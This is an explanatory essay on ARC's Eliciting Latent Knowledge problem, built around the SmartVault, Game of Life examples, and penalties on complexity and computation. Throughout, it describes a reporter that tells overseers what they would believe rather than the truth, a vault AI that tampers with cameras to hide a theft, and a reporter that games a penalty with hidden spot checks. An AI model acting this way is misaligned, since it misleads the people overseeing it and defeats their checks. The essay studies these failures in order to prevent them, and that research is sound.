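# When translating a model's knowledge into human terms is costly or ill-defined

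## The problem: getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking; the model may have observed the fact directly or inferred it. ARC announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model that represents the world in variables unfamiliar to people must translate them into human terms to answer a question honestly.

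### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators (the devices that move, lock and shut things). Nobody can work all the actuators well by hand, so the owners train an AI to do it. The central part of the AI is a predictor. It takes the images a camera has recorded so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch and judge predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence whose video people would like best.

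The owners judge a plan by how it ends on screen, so they never have to understand it. But a plan can end well on screen even though the diamond is gone. A thief might leave a convincing fake, or somebody might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. A wide enough search will find plans like these, and they will score well. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system might get round any set of sensors, and partly because they dislike a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

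A more direct remedy is to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. It predicted the picture correctly, which it could hardly have done without representing, somewhere in its computation, the tampering that produces the picture. If the owners could get the answer its computation has in effect already produced, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the theft works. So they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language.

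The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions people can answer. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough to notice, and people label what happened. Developers train the reporter on these labels and hope it keeps answering correctly when the AI's plans get cleverer.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

Whether that hope is sound depends on how the predictor reasons, which nobody knows in advance. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a simple case in which the predictor uses a Bayes net. This is a graph in which each node is a variable, arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it, and each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and reads off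 its prediction for the second part of the video. A human labeller also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. The labeller sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the values of the other nodes, and uses the relevant nodes to answer the question.

Suppose the predictor has a node for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human net has one variable, "where is the diamond?", with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translating between them is easy. A reporter can go through the positions until it finds the diamond, see which of the human's options covers that position, and set the variable to that option. The owners want the direct translator, which is a reporter that does this for every human variable and then answers as a person holding those beliefs would.

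The fear is of getting a human simulator. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, including the predicted part of the video, and runs the human's own inference on them. It then answers with what a person would believe after watching.

A little notation shows how close the two are. Write ω for the video and actions, s for a state of the world in human terms, s′ for a state in the predictor's terms, P and P′ for the corresponding probability distributions, and c for the translation from s′ to s. Let A turn a question q and a set of human-style beliefs into an answer. Then:

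- human simulator: A(q, P(s | ω))
- direct translator: A(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Only the second formula contains c. The formulas give different results only when the camera misleads. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this contrast with two vaults that look the same on screen. The answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" are below, with two training cases added.

| Case | Camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
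|---|---|---|---|
| Training, diamond safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training, clumsy theft | Thief taking the diamond | No | No |
| Later, theft behind a hacked camera | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No |

The training set contains no cases like the last row, because people could not label them correctly. On the cases it does contain, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss, the number that measures a model's errors in training. Nothing in the data steers gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters little by little to lower the loss, toward one reporter over the other. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a lower loss than the reporter that answers truthfully. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels because they consider the problem hard enough without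 errors.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment, the model and whoever evaluates its answers in a causal diagram, and consider models that act optimally under every shift in conditions they were trained for. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such model ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. This second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but honest models could still be common in practice, and methods that look at more than behaviour could still work. Both results assume that the model and its developers share one set of variables,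 so the difficulty arises even when nothing needs translating.

### Where the problem came from

Researchers worried about mismatches between models of the world before ELK. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent changes its ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world. For example, an agent may be told to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc tentatively proposed mapping new states to old ones, and tried this on a corridor that an agent thought had four locations but that turned out to have five. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the task of specifying an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing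 power. A related article, *ontology identification*, explains that this is hard because an arbitrary program may predict an agent's senses very well, but there is still no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, applied the question to trained models. In his example, a model predicts what Alice will say by representing her thoughts, but we can't ask it what she is thinking. One of his follow-up posts in 2021, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, contrasts an "intended policy" of answering honestly with an "instrumental policy" of gaming the loss, for instance by predicting what people would say. These policies closely resemble the two reporters in the ARC report, which came out that December. A prize contest early the next year drew 197 proposals.

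Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) still use this distinction in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to motivate a method that tells a language model, during training, how reliable its evaluator is. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the situation in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and then tested ways of extracting it. The name is now also used for work on a network's internals. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a video model, describes the field's aim as finding patterns inside a model that track the truth even when its output does not.

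In that work, an activation is one of the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a particular input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, which researchers often take to be a direction in the space of its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. The distinction between the two reporters also applies to probes, because a probe that seems to detect "there is a diamond" may in fact detect "a person would think there is a diamond".

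### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues work on ELK with pen and paper, as a game between two players. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the predictor and the human might reason, and the builder says which reporter training should produce in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can challenge the case by demanding more detail until a contradiction appears, or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the challenge fails, the builder needs a new strategy, and if it succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. The first strategy, training on easy questions, failed in the case where the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, because training might produce the human simulator.

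One coherent bad case is enough to defeat a proposal, however unlikely the case is. Christiano explains in *My research methodology* (2021) that he wants a method that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn, and that thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is much quicker than working out how the algorithm behaves in general. The ARC report adds a safety reason: a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. The drawback is that defeating a proposal this way doesn't show how likely the failure is.

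The word "coherent" matters in this rule. Christiano once attacked a proposal by imagining a predictor that simulates the whole world atom by atom. He dropped the story when he noticed that such a predictor is impossible, because it would have to simulate the computer it runs on. A repaired version held up. In that version, the predictor reasons at a lower level than humans do but still takes shortcuts.

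The standing objection is that no trained network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano replies that capable networks will probably do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and that he has seen no proposal that works *because* a network is messy. His reply seems right as a defence of the test, since a strategy that is supposed to work for every predictor should work for a Bayes net. We would still need experiments to find out whether real networks resemble the bad cases.

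The rules also limit what the breaker may count as a failure. Christiano and colleagues require that the model give a bad answer while knowing better, and they spell this out in three conditions:

1. The model understands the question. It is sufficient that the model could predict people's answers to more or less any hypothetical that clarifies the words.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question must concern something concrete, and the situation must be a central example. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off qualifies; one who replaces its atoms singly over many years does not.
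3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The plainest evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

Nobody has a formal definition of "knows" for the third condition. ARC instead offers informal signs, mainly that something in the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this tracking helps explain the model's low loss. ARC calls the resulting problem, which excludes borderline cases, the narrow version of ELK.

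After the first round, the builder proposes getting better data by having the person who planned the tampering label the video, since that person knows what happened. The breaker replies with a reporter that does the best inference it can within the human Bayes net, checking for every trick a human might have devised. This reporter goes wrong only when a theft exploits something no human understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors. The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people more science. The breaker points out that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any human-style investigation. And if people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, that net may have no node for "diamond" at all, which is one of several kinds of ontology mismatch.

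### Three assumptions about the translation

Having exhausted approaches based on better data, Christiano and colleagues turn to regularisers, which are penalties added to the training loss for some property of the reporter other than its answers. A penalty could break the tie between the two reporters if the direct translator reliably had less of the penalised property. Most of the hopeful arguments for this assume something about the translation c, so c needs scrutiny.

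The first assumption is that c is short. A human simulator has to contain the entire human model of the world, while a direct translator needs only the rules that connect human concepts to the predictor's variables. If those rules are shorter than the human model, a penalty on complexity favours honesty. The second assumption is that c takes little computation to run. The predictor has already done the hard inference, so a translator might just look up the result, while a simulator must work through the human net again. A penalty on computation would then favour the translator. ARC also asks that a solution add little to the computation needed to train and run the original model, since developers might otherwise leave it out.

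Both arguments depend on c being well defined, meaning that there is a correct translation for the reporter to find. In the (x, y, z) example, all three assumptions hold. The rule can be stated in one sentence, applying it takes one pass through the positions, and nobody would dispute the result. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues describe the correct translation informally but do not define it. In their description, the predictor's net and the human's net each correspond to reality in some way that makes their predictions good, and the correct translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. They concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or why such functions should exist.

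## Translations that are too long to write down

Translating positions (x, y, z) into "inside the SmartVault" takes one sentence because the predictor and its owners divide the world in much the same way, into places and the things that occupy them. Christiano and colleagues think a trained predictor could differ from people far more than this, and they describe three kinds of mismatch.

### Finer, coarser and messy mismatches

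The predictor's ontology may be finer than the human one. People reason about rigid bodies, fluids and many things they don't quite understand, while the predictor may represent only atoms and empty space. Or people may describe the world using the standard model of particle physics while the predictor represents vibrating strings.

An AI's model of the world may instead be coarser than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about memes and societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It should still predict quite well what a particular person will say. But no variable in its model represents what that person wants, so training a reporter to answer questions about the AI's knowledge may produce one that gives whatever answer an observer would reach.

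A messy mismatch has no clean levels. Rules of thumb about how to think might be mixed with beliefs about particular things, or the model might use many correlations that capture real regularities but don't form a hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures and computations but could not recognise many others. Parts of such a model may have no short explanation, and more capable models may be even harder to understand.

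They doubt that the deep physical mismatch will occur. If it did, they would expect it to be relatively easy to handle, since people could track how the new structures make up the old ones, and a suitable penalty would probably pick out the translation. They worry by far the most about the messy kind. They also find it plausible that AI systems will think in familiar terms, but say nobody knows enough to be confident. However, their one fully worked example of a long translation is a finer mismatch, and they have only sketches for the messy kind.

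### Why a preference for simplicity can pick the simulator

The description length of a reporter is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed language. This length is h for the human simulator and t for the direct translator. Most of the simulator's length comes from the human model, which doesn't get longer when the predictor gets bigger, so h is roughly constant. But each function in c must specify which of the predictor's variables add up to a given human concept, so t depends on the predictor's size, N.

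Since the two reporters tie on the training questions, even a small penalty on description length decides between them. It picks the translator as long as

t(N) < h

and it picks the simulator once t(N) > h. If t keeps growing with N, there is some size past which any preference for simplicity favours the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this growth in complexity with a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. The function that finds a person plausibly gets more complicated with each layer added between the human and the predictor, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. Training a reporter on one narrow question helps, because the translator then needs only a few of the functions in c, while the simulator still needs the whole human model. But this only raises the predictor size at which the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.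 The researchers also don't expect much from changing how complexity is measured, because essentially all such methods, including stopping training early and penalising large parameters, would meet the same counterexample.

It isn't certain that h stays fixed. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines the human model as everything people understand after AI assistants have helped them, within a limited computing budget. A bigger budget would make that model longer, so h might grow as fast as t. In its hard case, ARC assumes that it doesn't. That assumption is coherent, since there may be a limit to how complicated a theory people can come to understand, but nobody has shown that there is one.

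On the other hand, h may be an overestimate of how much complexity the simulator adds. A predictor trained on a world that includes people already has to model how they react, and a reporter could reuse that model. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier post that grew out of a week's work with Christiano, makes this point about its own version of the problem. The system needs both world models anyway, one to predict and one to understand the questions, so getting from one to the other through the observations takes very few extra bits. Christiano and colleagues choose not to rely on this reuse. Even if a method prevented it, a reporter could still model people on its own, which might be simpler than translating.

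### The Game of Life, worked through

To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues move it from the vault to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid world in which each cell is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The predictor has learned these rules. It holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, discards the histories that contradict what it has observed, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. To predict, it continues the remaining histories and determines what an observer would see.

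Humans in this world can't see cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From the way these counts change they infer objects, much as people infer an apple from a round, red, shiny patch. Their whole theory of the world fits in a table:

| Type | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Objects collide |
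| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

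Active and Stable are catch-all terms for patterns that people can't make sense of. The lettered types correspond to exact arrangements of cells. For instance, D is the pattern that players of the game call a glider. A person who knows that a D is at (4, 10) at step 30 expects it to be at (5, 11) at step 34.

Every question has the form "What is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" With s′ now a history of cells and ω the observed counts, each reporter goes through the cell histories, weights each one by its probability P′(s′ | ω), and adds up a score:

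- direct translator: the score is 1 if s′ contains the object's cell pattern at that place and time, and 0 otherwise
- human simulator: the score is the probability that a person would give to the object's being there, after seeing the counts that s′ produces

The translator and the simulator can give different answers, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a still object, like A but larger, has 400 cells, and a churning pattern has births and deaths that always balance, so its count also stays at 400. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* uses a self-regulating pattern like this as its version of a hacked camera. Suppose also that the predictor gives the churning pattern a probability of 0.9 and the still object 0.1, while a person who sees a steady 400 is 95% sure that it's the still object. The translator then gives the still object a probability of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1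 × 1 = 0.1, while the simulator gives it 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95. If no self-regulating patterns appear in training, the training data won't reveal this difference.

Even the translator's answers can baffle people. The same post considers glider guns, patterns that keep producing gliders. If people have no concept of a glider gun and see only churning soup, an honest report that a billion gliders are about to come out of it will seem almost impossible to them.

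Christiano and colleagues assume that both reporters need little code to read off the counts, check whether a pattern sits at a location, and check whether an object history contains an object. The comparison of their lengths therefore depends on the remaining code, which is a dictionary giving the cell pattern for each object in the translator, and the human theory of how objects behave (the table above) in the simulator.

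For the objects in the table, the translator is much shorter. An A is a 2 by 2 square, and a snapshot of a D fits in a 3 by 3 square. But with larger objects, the dictionary would grow in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns, because it has to record each cell. The human theory would grow more slowly, presumably because a bigger object only changes some entries for size and speed, and larger numbers need few extra digits.

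As an invented example, suppose the rule table takes 2,000 bits and an object is a pattern of n by n cells. At one bit per cell, a template for the object takes up to n² bits.

| n | Template (bits) | Rule table (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2,000 | Direct translator |
| 44 | 1,936 | 2,000 | Direct translator |
| 45 | 2,025 | 2,000 | Human simulator |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Human simulator |

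The lines cross near n = 45, or just past n = 20 if the reporter needs templates for all five lettered types. Adding 20 bits to the rule table for every doubling of n barely changes the crossing point, since a single template then overtakes the table at n = 46.

The weak point is the phrase "up to", because a template needs the full n² bits only if it can't be compressed. A solid square of a million live cells takes a few dozen bits to describe. So does a large pattern that grows from a small seed, since one can give the seed and the number of steps. Most patterns can't be compressed much. There are far fewer short descriptions than patterns, so fewer than one pattern in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But that applies to patterns drawn at random, and the things people name aren't random. They hold together, move as a unit, and turn up often enough to be worth naming. The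 example shows that a translation *can* be longer than the human model, but it gives no reason to think that translations of everyday concepts usually are.

It also assumes that the predictor works with cells throughout. A predictor that switched between a model of cells and a model of gliders would pose a different problem.

### A huge predictor with short laws

ARC's prize announcement lists a separate hard case, in which the predictor's net is enormous but has a shorter description than the human's net. Three rules can likewise generate everything on a Game of Life board of any size. Simple physical laws can drive simulations that take a lot of computation, and simple habits of thought can apply very widely. A neural network could have this property if it reused the same parameters many times in different parts of its computation.

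The case matters because it stops a more ingenious penalty from working. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, and the same test would yield gibberish with most other predictors. The human simulator only reads the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that stores video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

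Behind this lies the thought that the translator's parameters could do double duty. Somebody who already has the human model and the dictionary knows a lot about the predictor, and could use that knowledge to describe the predictor more briefly. Let p be the length of the predictor's own description, and let r be the number of those bits that the translator makes unnecessary. Then the total lengths are:

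- predictor with human simulator: p + h
- predictor with direct translator: p + t − r

So the translator can win even when t is larger than h, provided that r makes up the difference. But r can't be more than p, because nobody can save more bits on a description than it contains. If t is greater than h + p, double duty can't rescue the translator. Two invented cases show the effect, with all figures in bits:

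| Predictor | p | h | t | r | Total with simulator | Total with translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and irregular | 50,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 52,000 | 51,000 |
| Short laws | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,100 | 10,000 |

A bad reporter can also game the penalty directly. It memorises what the predictor should look like and makes a random spot check before each answer. If the check fails, it outputs nonsense; otherwise, it simulates a human as usual. Such a reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score, and a short predictor takes little to memorise. The Alignment Research Center's prize results describe a related strategy that also penalises reporters that come *close* to being consistent with many predictors. That seems aimed at simulators with an added check, but it doesn't change the limit on r.

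A real predictor needs information about what the world is like to begin with, as well as its laws. That includes the fact that rooms tend to contain people, so the predictor must contain its whole model of human psychology, and perhaps no good predictor is short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps the translator. Both reporters fully characterise how people answer questions, so both save the same bits on the human part of the predictor, and any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest. They add that the question isn't completely settled.

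### How long real translations might be

Christiano and colleagues raise one objection to the physics example: t can't keep growing for ever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. Strictly, this barely weakens the argument, since t only has to exceed h. But h is the length of a person's entire picture of the world, so t would have to be very long, and nobody has measured either quantity. In the SmartVault example, the finer mismatch looks harmless. A diamond is a repeating lattice of carbon atoms, which a chemist can specify in a line or two, though "a person" would take longer. For the messy kind of mismatch, Christiano and colleagues point out that existing networks already look complex enough for translation to be complex too. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a network may also look complicated because the observer lacks the right description of it.

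The difficulty depends heavily on the form of c. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear translation, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features, so c is a grid of weights. Enough independent examples determine a linear map completely, so the paper can show that human judgements about situations people understand also determine the judgements for the remaining situations, as long as the understood ones are varied enough. Under this assumption, training on easy questions works, although it was the first strategy to fail in ARC's game.

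A more modest hope is that the model already contains the translation, and a reporter only needs to find it. Collin Burns helped develop a method that searches a model's activations for features that behave like truth. According to *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, he expects a model to have only about three such features, so two bits would be enough to pick one out. The post argues that there could be more, because GPT models play roles so well that they may capture much of the diversity of human viewpoints. This is a weak objection about length, since 20 bits are enough to choose among a million viewpoints, but it is hard to know which 20 bits to write. In a messy mismatch, there may also be no truth feature to choose.

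The deepest reply is that a concept may not need a template. For a predictor that reasons about quarks, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could describe diamond as some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, then search a given family of functions for one that fits these facts. Everything else that people know about diamonds would follow as a prediction, which would confirm that the search had found the right function. This description could be much shorter than the human simulator, which also has to contain all those other facts. This approach also looks most promising where double duty fails, because a predictor with short laws ought to have a compressible translation.

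However, a few facts can't single out one 45 by 45 template on their own. That takes 2,025 bits, and "hard and sparkly" supplies far fewer. The facts are enough only if the predictor rules out most templates because few configurations are common in the world it models. In the Game of Life, "the most common thing that moves" would probably identify the glider without a template. So the reply amounts to claiming that the patterns behind human concepts are compressible given the predictor. This is probably right for things with everyday names, since people learned those names from limited experience.

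The remaining difficulty is choosing which family of functions to search. The family has to exclude the human simulator, because whatever looks like a diamond to people will also seem to them to fit the facts they know about diamonds. In the Game of Life, one can restrict the search to functions that test for a fixed pattern of cells. Nobody knows the corresponding restriction for a messy network. Christiano and colleagues would use machine learning to look for it, but they are not sure it exists.

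If ELK has a general solution, that also limits how far t can exceed h. Suppose some method can work out the correct translation between any predictor and any human model. Then "apply this method to these two models" is itself a description of c. A reporter that can read the predictor needs only the human model and the method, so the translator is longer than the simulator by at most the length of the method, however big the predictor gets. A translation is therefore "too long" only for a reporter that has to write it out in full instead of working it out afresh, though working it out might take an enormous search.

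## Translations that take too much computation

A program with a short description can still take far too long to run. The essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a program that searches for a mathematical proof by trying every string of 1,000 bits. It needs only a few lines of code, but the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. The essay also describes the opposite case, a table that lists a person's next remark after every possible conversation. The table would be too big to fit in the observable universe, but answering from it takes only a lookup. A reporter's running time is therefore separate from its description length, and developers could try penalising running time instead.

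### Reading a very large predictor

Such a penalty relies on the hope that looking up the predictor's results takes less computation than running the human net. Christiano and colleagues argue that this can fail when the predictor is bigger. If it has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question might require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each look takes little. The Alignment Research Center's prize rules make this more exact by assuming that each node of the human net depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's net. The translator's work then grows in proportion to the predictor's size, while the simulator's work stays the same because the human net doesn't grow.

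Let f be the fraction of the predictor's N nodes that a concept depends on, and s the number of steps the simulator takes. At one step per node, the translator takes fN steps, so the penalty favours the simulator once N > s/f. Here is how that looks with invented values of 1% for f and 10⁹ for s:

| Predictor's nodes | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | Direct translator |
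| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | Human simulator |

Christiano and colleagues reach the same result in the Game of Life. To check whether a large object is at some location, the translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator checks object histories against the block counts people see. Christiano and colleagues assume that people in a world of larger objects would also count in larger blocks, so the simulator's work grows more slowly.

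The translator may not have to match every cell. Suppose the patterns it must tell apart always differ in at least 10% of their cells. Fifty random cells would then miss the difference only about 0.5% of the time, however large the patterns were. Many everyday concepts are probably robust in this way. A jeweller, for example, can identify a diamond without inspecting every carbon atom. The breaker can respond with a concept that no sample reveals, such as whether an odd number of 10¹¹ nodes are switched on. If the nodes are like independent coin tosses, reading all but one of them gives no clue to the answer. This concept is coherent, but it doesn't much resemble "diamond" or "person".

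### Work the predictor has already done

Christiano and colleagues offer a different reply on the builder's behalf. The simulator's computation isn't constant, because their simulator does the best inference it can, and inference in the human net can be very hard. Suppose the simulator must consider 40 possible hidden causes to interpret a video, each present or absent, and has no shortcut. That makes 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹², which is ten times the translator's work in the last row of the table. The predictor may have already done this inference while making its prediction, so that the translator only has to read off the result. Bigger predictors do more inference, so the computation this saves might grow as fast as the computation needed to read them.

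The breaker replies that the saving in computation matters only if training includes questions that are hard for the simulator. Hard inference problems are common, but they don't favour either reporter if the predictor can't solve them. In an extreme case, decrypting a message would take a prohibitive amount of computation for the predictor too, so neither reporter could say what the message was. A useful question would have to be slow for the simulator but already answered inside the predictor, and people would have to know the answer in order to label it. In ARC's hard case, nobody who questions the reporter can think of such a question, so the simulator still needs little computation and the table remains correct.

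Even a supply of such questions might not be enough, because direct translation also has to be the best way to save time. A simulator could perhaps reuse a few of the predictor's intermediate results for the hard questions and keep imitating people for everything else.

Christiano and colleagues nonetheless say that this counterexample offers much more hope than the earlier ones. The breaker can defeat a penalty on length just by enlarging the predictor while the human model stays fixed. To defeat a penalty on computation, the breaker also has to maintain that no set of training questions would make honest answers take less computation than dishonest ones. That is much harder to be sure of, and according to the prize rules, someone designing the algorithm might find a trick for generating hard questions even if the people asking them can't.

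They would also accept a partial success. If the reporter with the lowest loss only contained a direct translator, as one useful part of a faster and less honest procedure, they think the hardest part of the problem would be solved. Developers would at least have found a task for which direct translation is useful, and could then try to extract the translator.

Comparing answers across inputs might provide hard questions. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but people can see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that simulates human judgment would report tampering only in that one, which should look odd to anyone who compares the two answers. To avoid such inconsistencies, a bad reporter would have to make each answer consistent with its answers on exponentially many other inputs it could be asked about.

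The reporter may be able to cheat with little computation here too. It mainly has to compensate for the human model's wrong predictions, and a model of modest size might be enough to find them. If the human net has size N, the modest model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, then consulting the modest model many times still takes far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues think this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may well give honesty a large advantage.

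### When buried information counts as knowledge

The assumption so far, that the predictor knows the answer, becomes doubtful if reading the answer out takes enough computation. Suppose the predictor predicts that a screen in the vault will show a certain ciphertext, the scrambled form of a message. With the usual public-key methods, the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, but few people would say that the predictor therefore knows it.

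Prime factors raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591. Both answers have the same content, so it is hard to say whether someone who can confirm the product but can't quickly find the factors knows them.

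Standard theories of knowledge have trouble accounting for the computation it takes to reach a conclusion. In epistemic logic, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible given its information (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*). But a truth of arithmetic holds in every world, so every agent knows it. And if P is true in all the worlds an agent considers possible, then so is everything that follows from P. Agents therefore know all the logical consequences of what they know, so anyone who knows the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

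Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to model agents who aren't logically omniscient: listing the sentences an agent knows, counting as knowledge only statements the agent is aware of, defining knowledge as whatever the agent's own algorithm can work out, and letting the agent consider "impossible" worlds, in which the laws of logic fail. A list does little to explain how the agent knows what's on it. The algorithmic approach suits ELK better, since a reporter is an algorithm for getting answers out of a predictor. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, combines it with impossible worlds to model agents who fall between perfect logicians and those who miss even the most obvious consequences. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) point out in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that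 nobody can tell what knowledge a set of written facts provides without specifying what reasoning to expect.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* suggests judging knowledge by whole families of questions. Someone can have a fast method for checking products without having one for finding factors, which explains why it is easier to check that 37 × 43 = 1591 than to find the factors of 1591. A reporter likewise has to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" for many states of the predictor, so one lucky answer is not enough. But every question belongs to many families. It can be hard for a person to tell whether a large number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell at once that it is. So an agent must have a fast method and also recognise that it applies.

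### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence on the reader into a measure. Let Y be what the reader wants to predict and X what it can look at. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader may use, each of which turns an observation into probabilities for the values of Y. A rule's surprise in a given case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true. Then:

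- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that rules in V can achieve when they see X
- H_V(Y) is the lowest they can achieve when they see nothing
- the usable information is I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The reader must be free to ignore X, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another.

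As an invented example, suppose a predictor stores two bits, a and b. Each is like a fair coin toss, and the diamond is in the vault exactly when they differ. Compare a reader that can use only one stored bit with a reader that can combine bits:

| What the predictor stores | Usable by the one-bit reader | Usable by the combining reader |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| a, b and whether they differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

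In the top row, the chance that the diamond is there remains one half whichever bit the one-bit reader picks. Its average surprise is 1 bit with or without access to the predictor, so the usable information is zero. The combining reader compares a with b, so its surprise is always zero. In the bottom row, the predictor has already compared a with b, so the one-bit reader also gets the whole answer.

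Shannon's mutual information is the same in every row, because processing data can never increase it. Processing can increase usable information, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with decryption. A ciphertext and its plaintext carry the same Shannon information about the topic of a message, but a reader who can process only ordinary language learns a good deal about the topic from the plaintext and almost nothing from the ciphertext. Usable information also depends on direction. Cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large primes seems to be one of them. A reader limited to fast programs can compute the product from the primes but can learn very little about the primes from the product.

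So Shannon's measure in effect assumes a logically omniscient reader, while V limits what the reader can compute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that if a trained network encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form, its activations can also hold plenty of total information about the property but little that a given reader can use. The two bits above are a small example, since a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of a and b, and gets nothing from them either.

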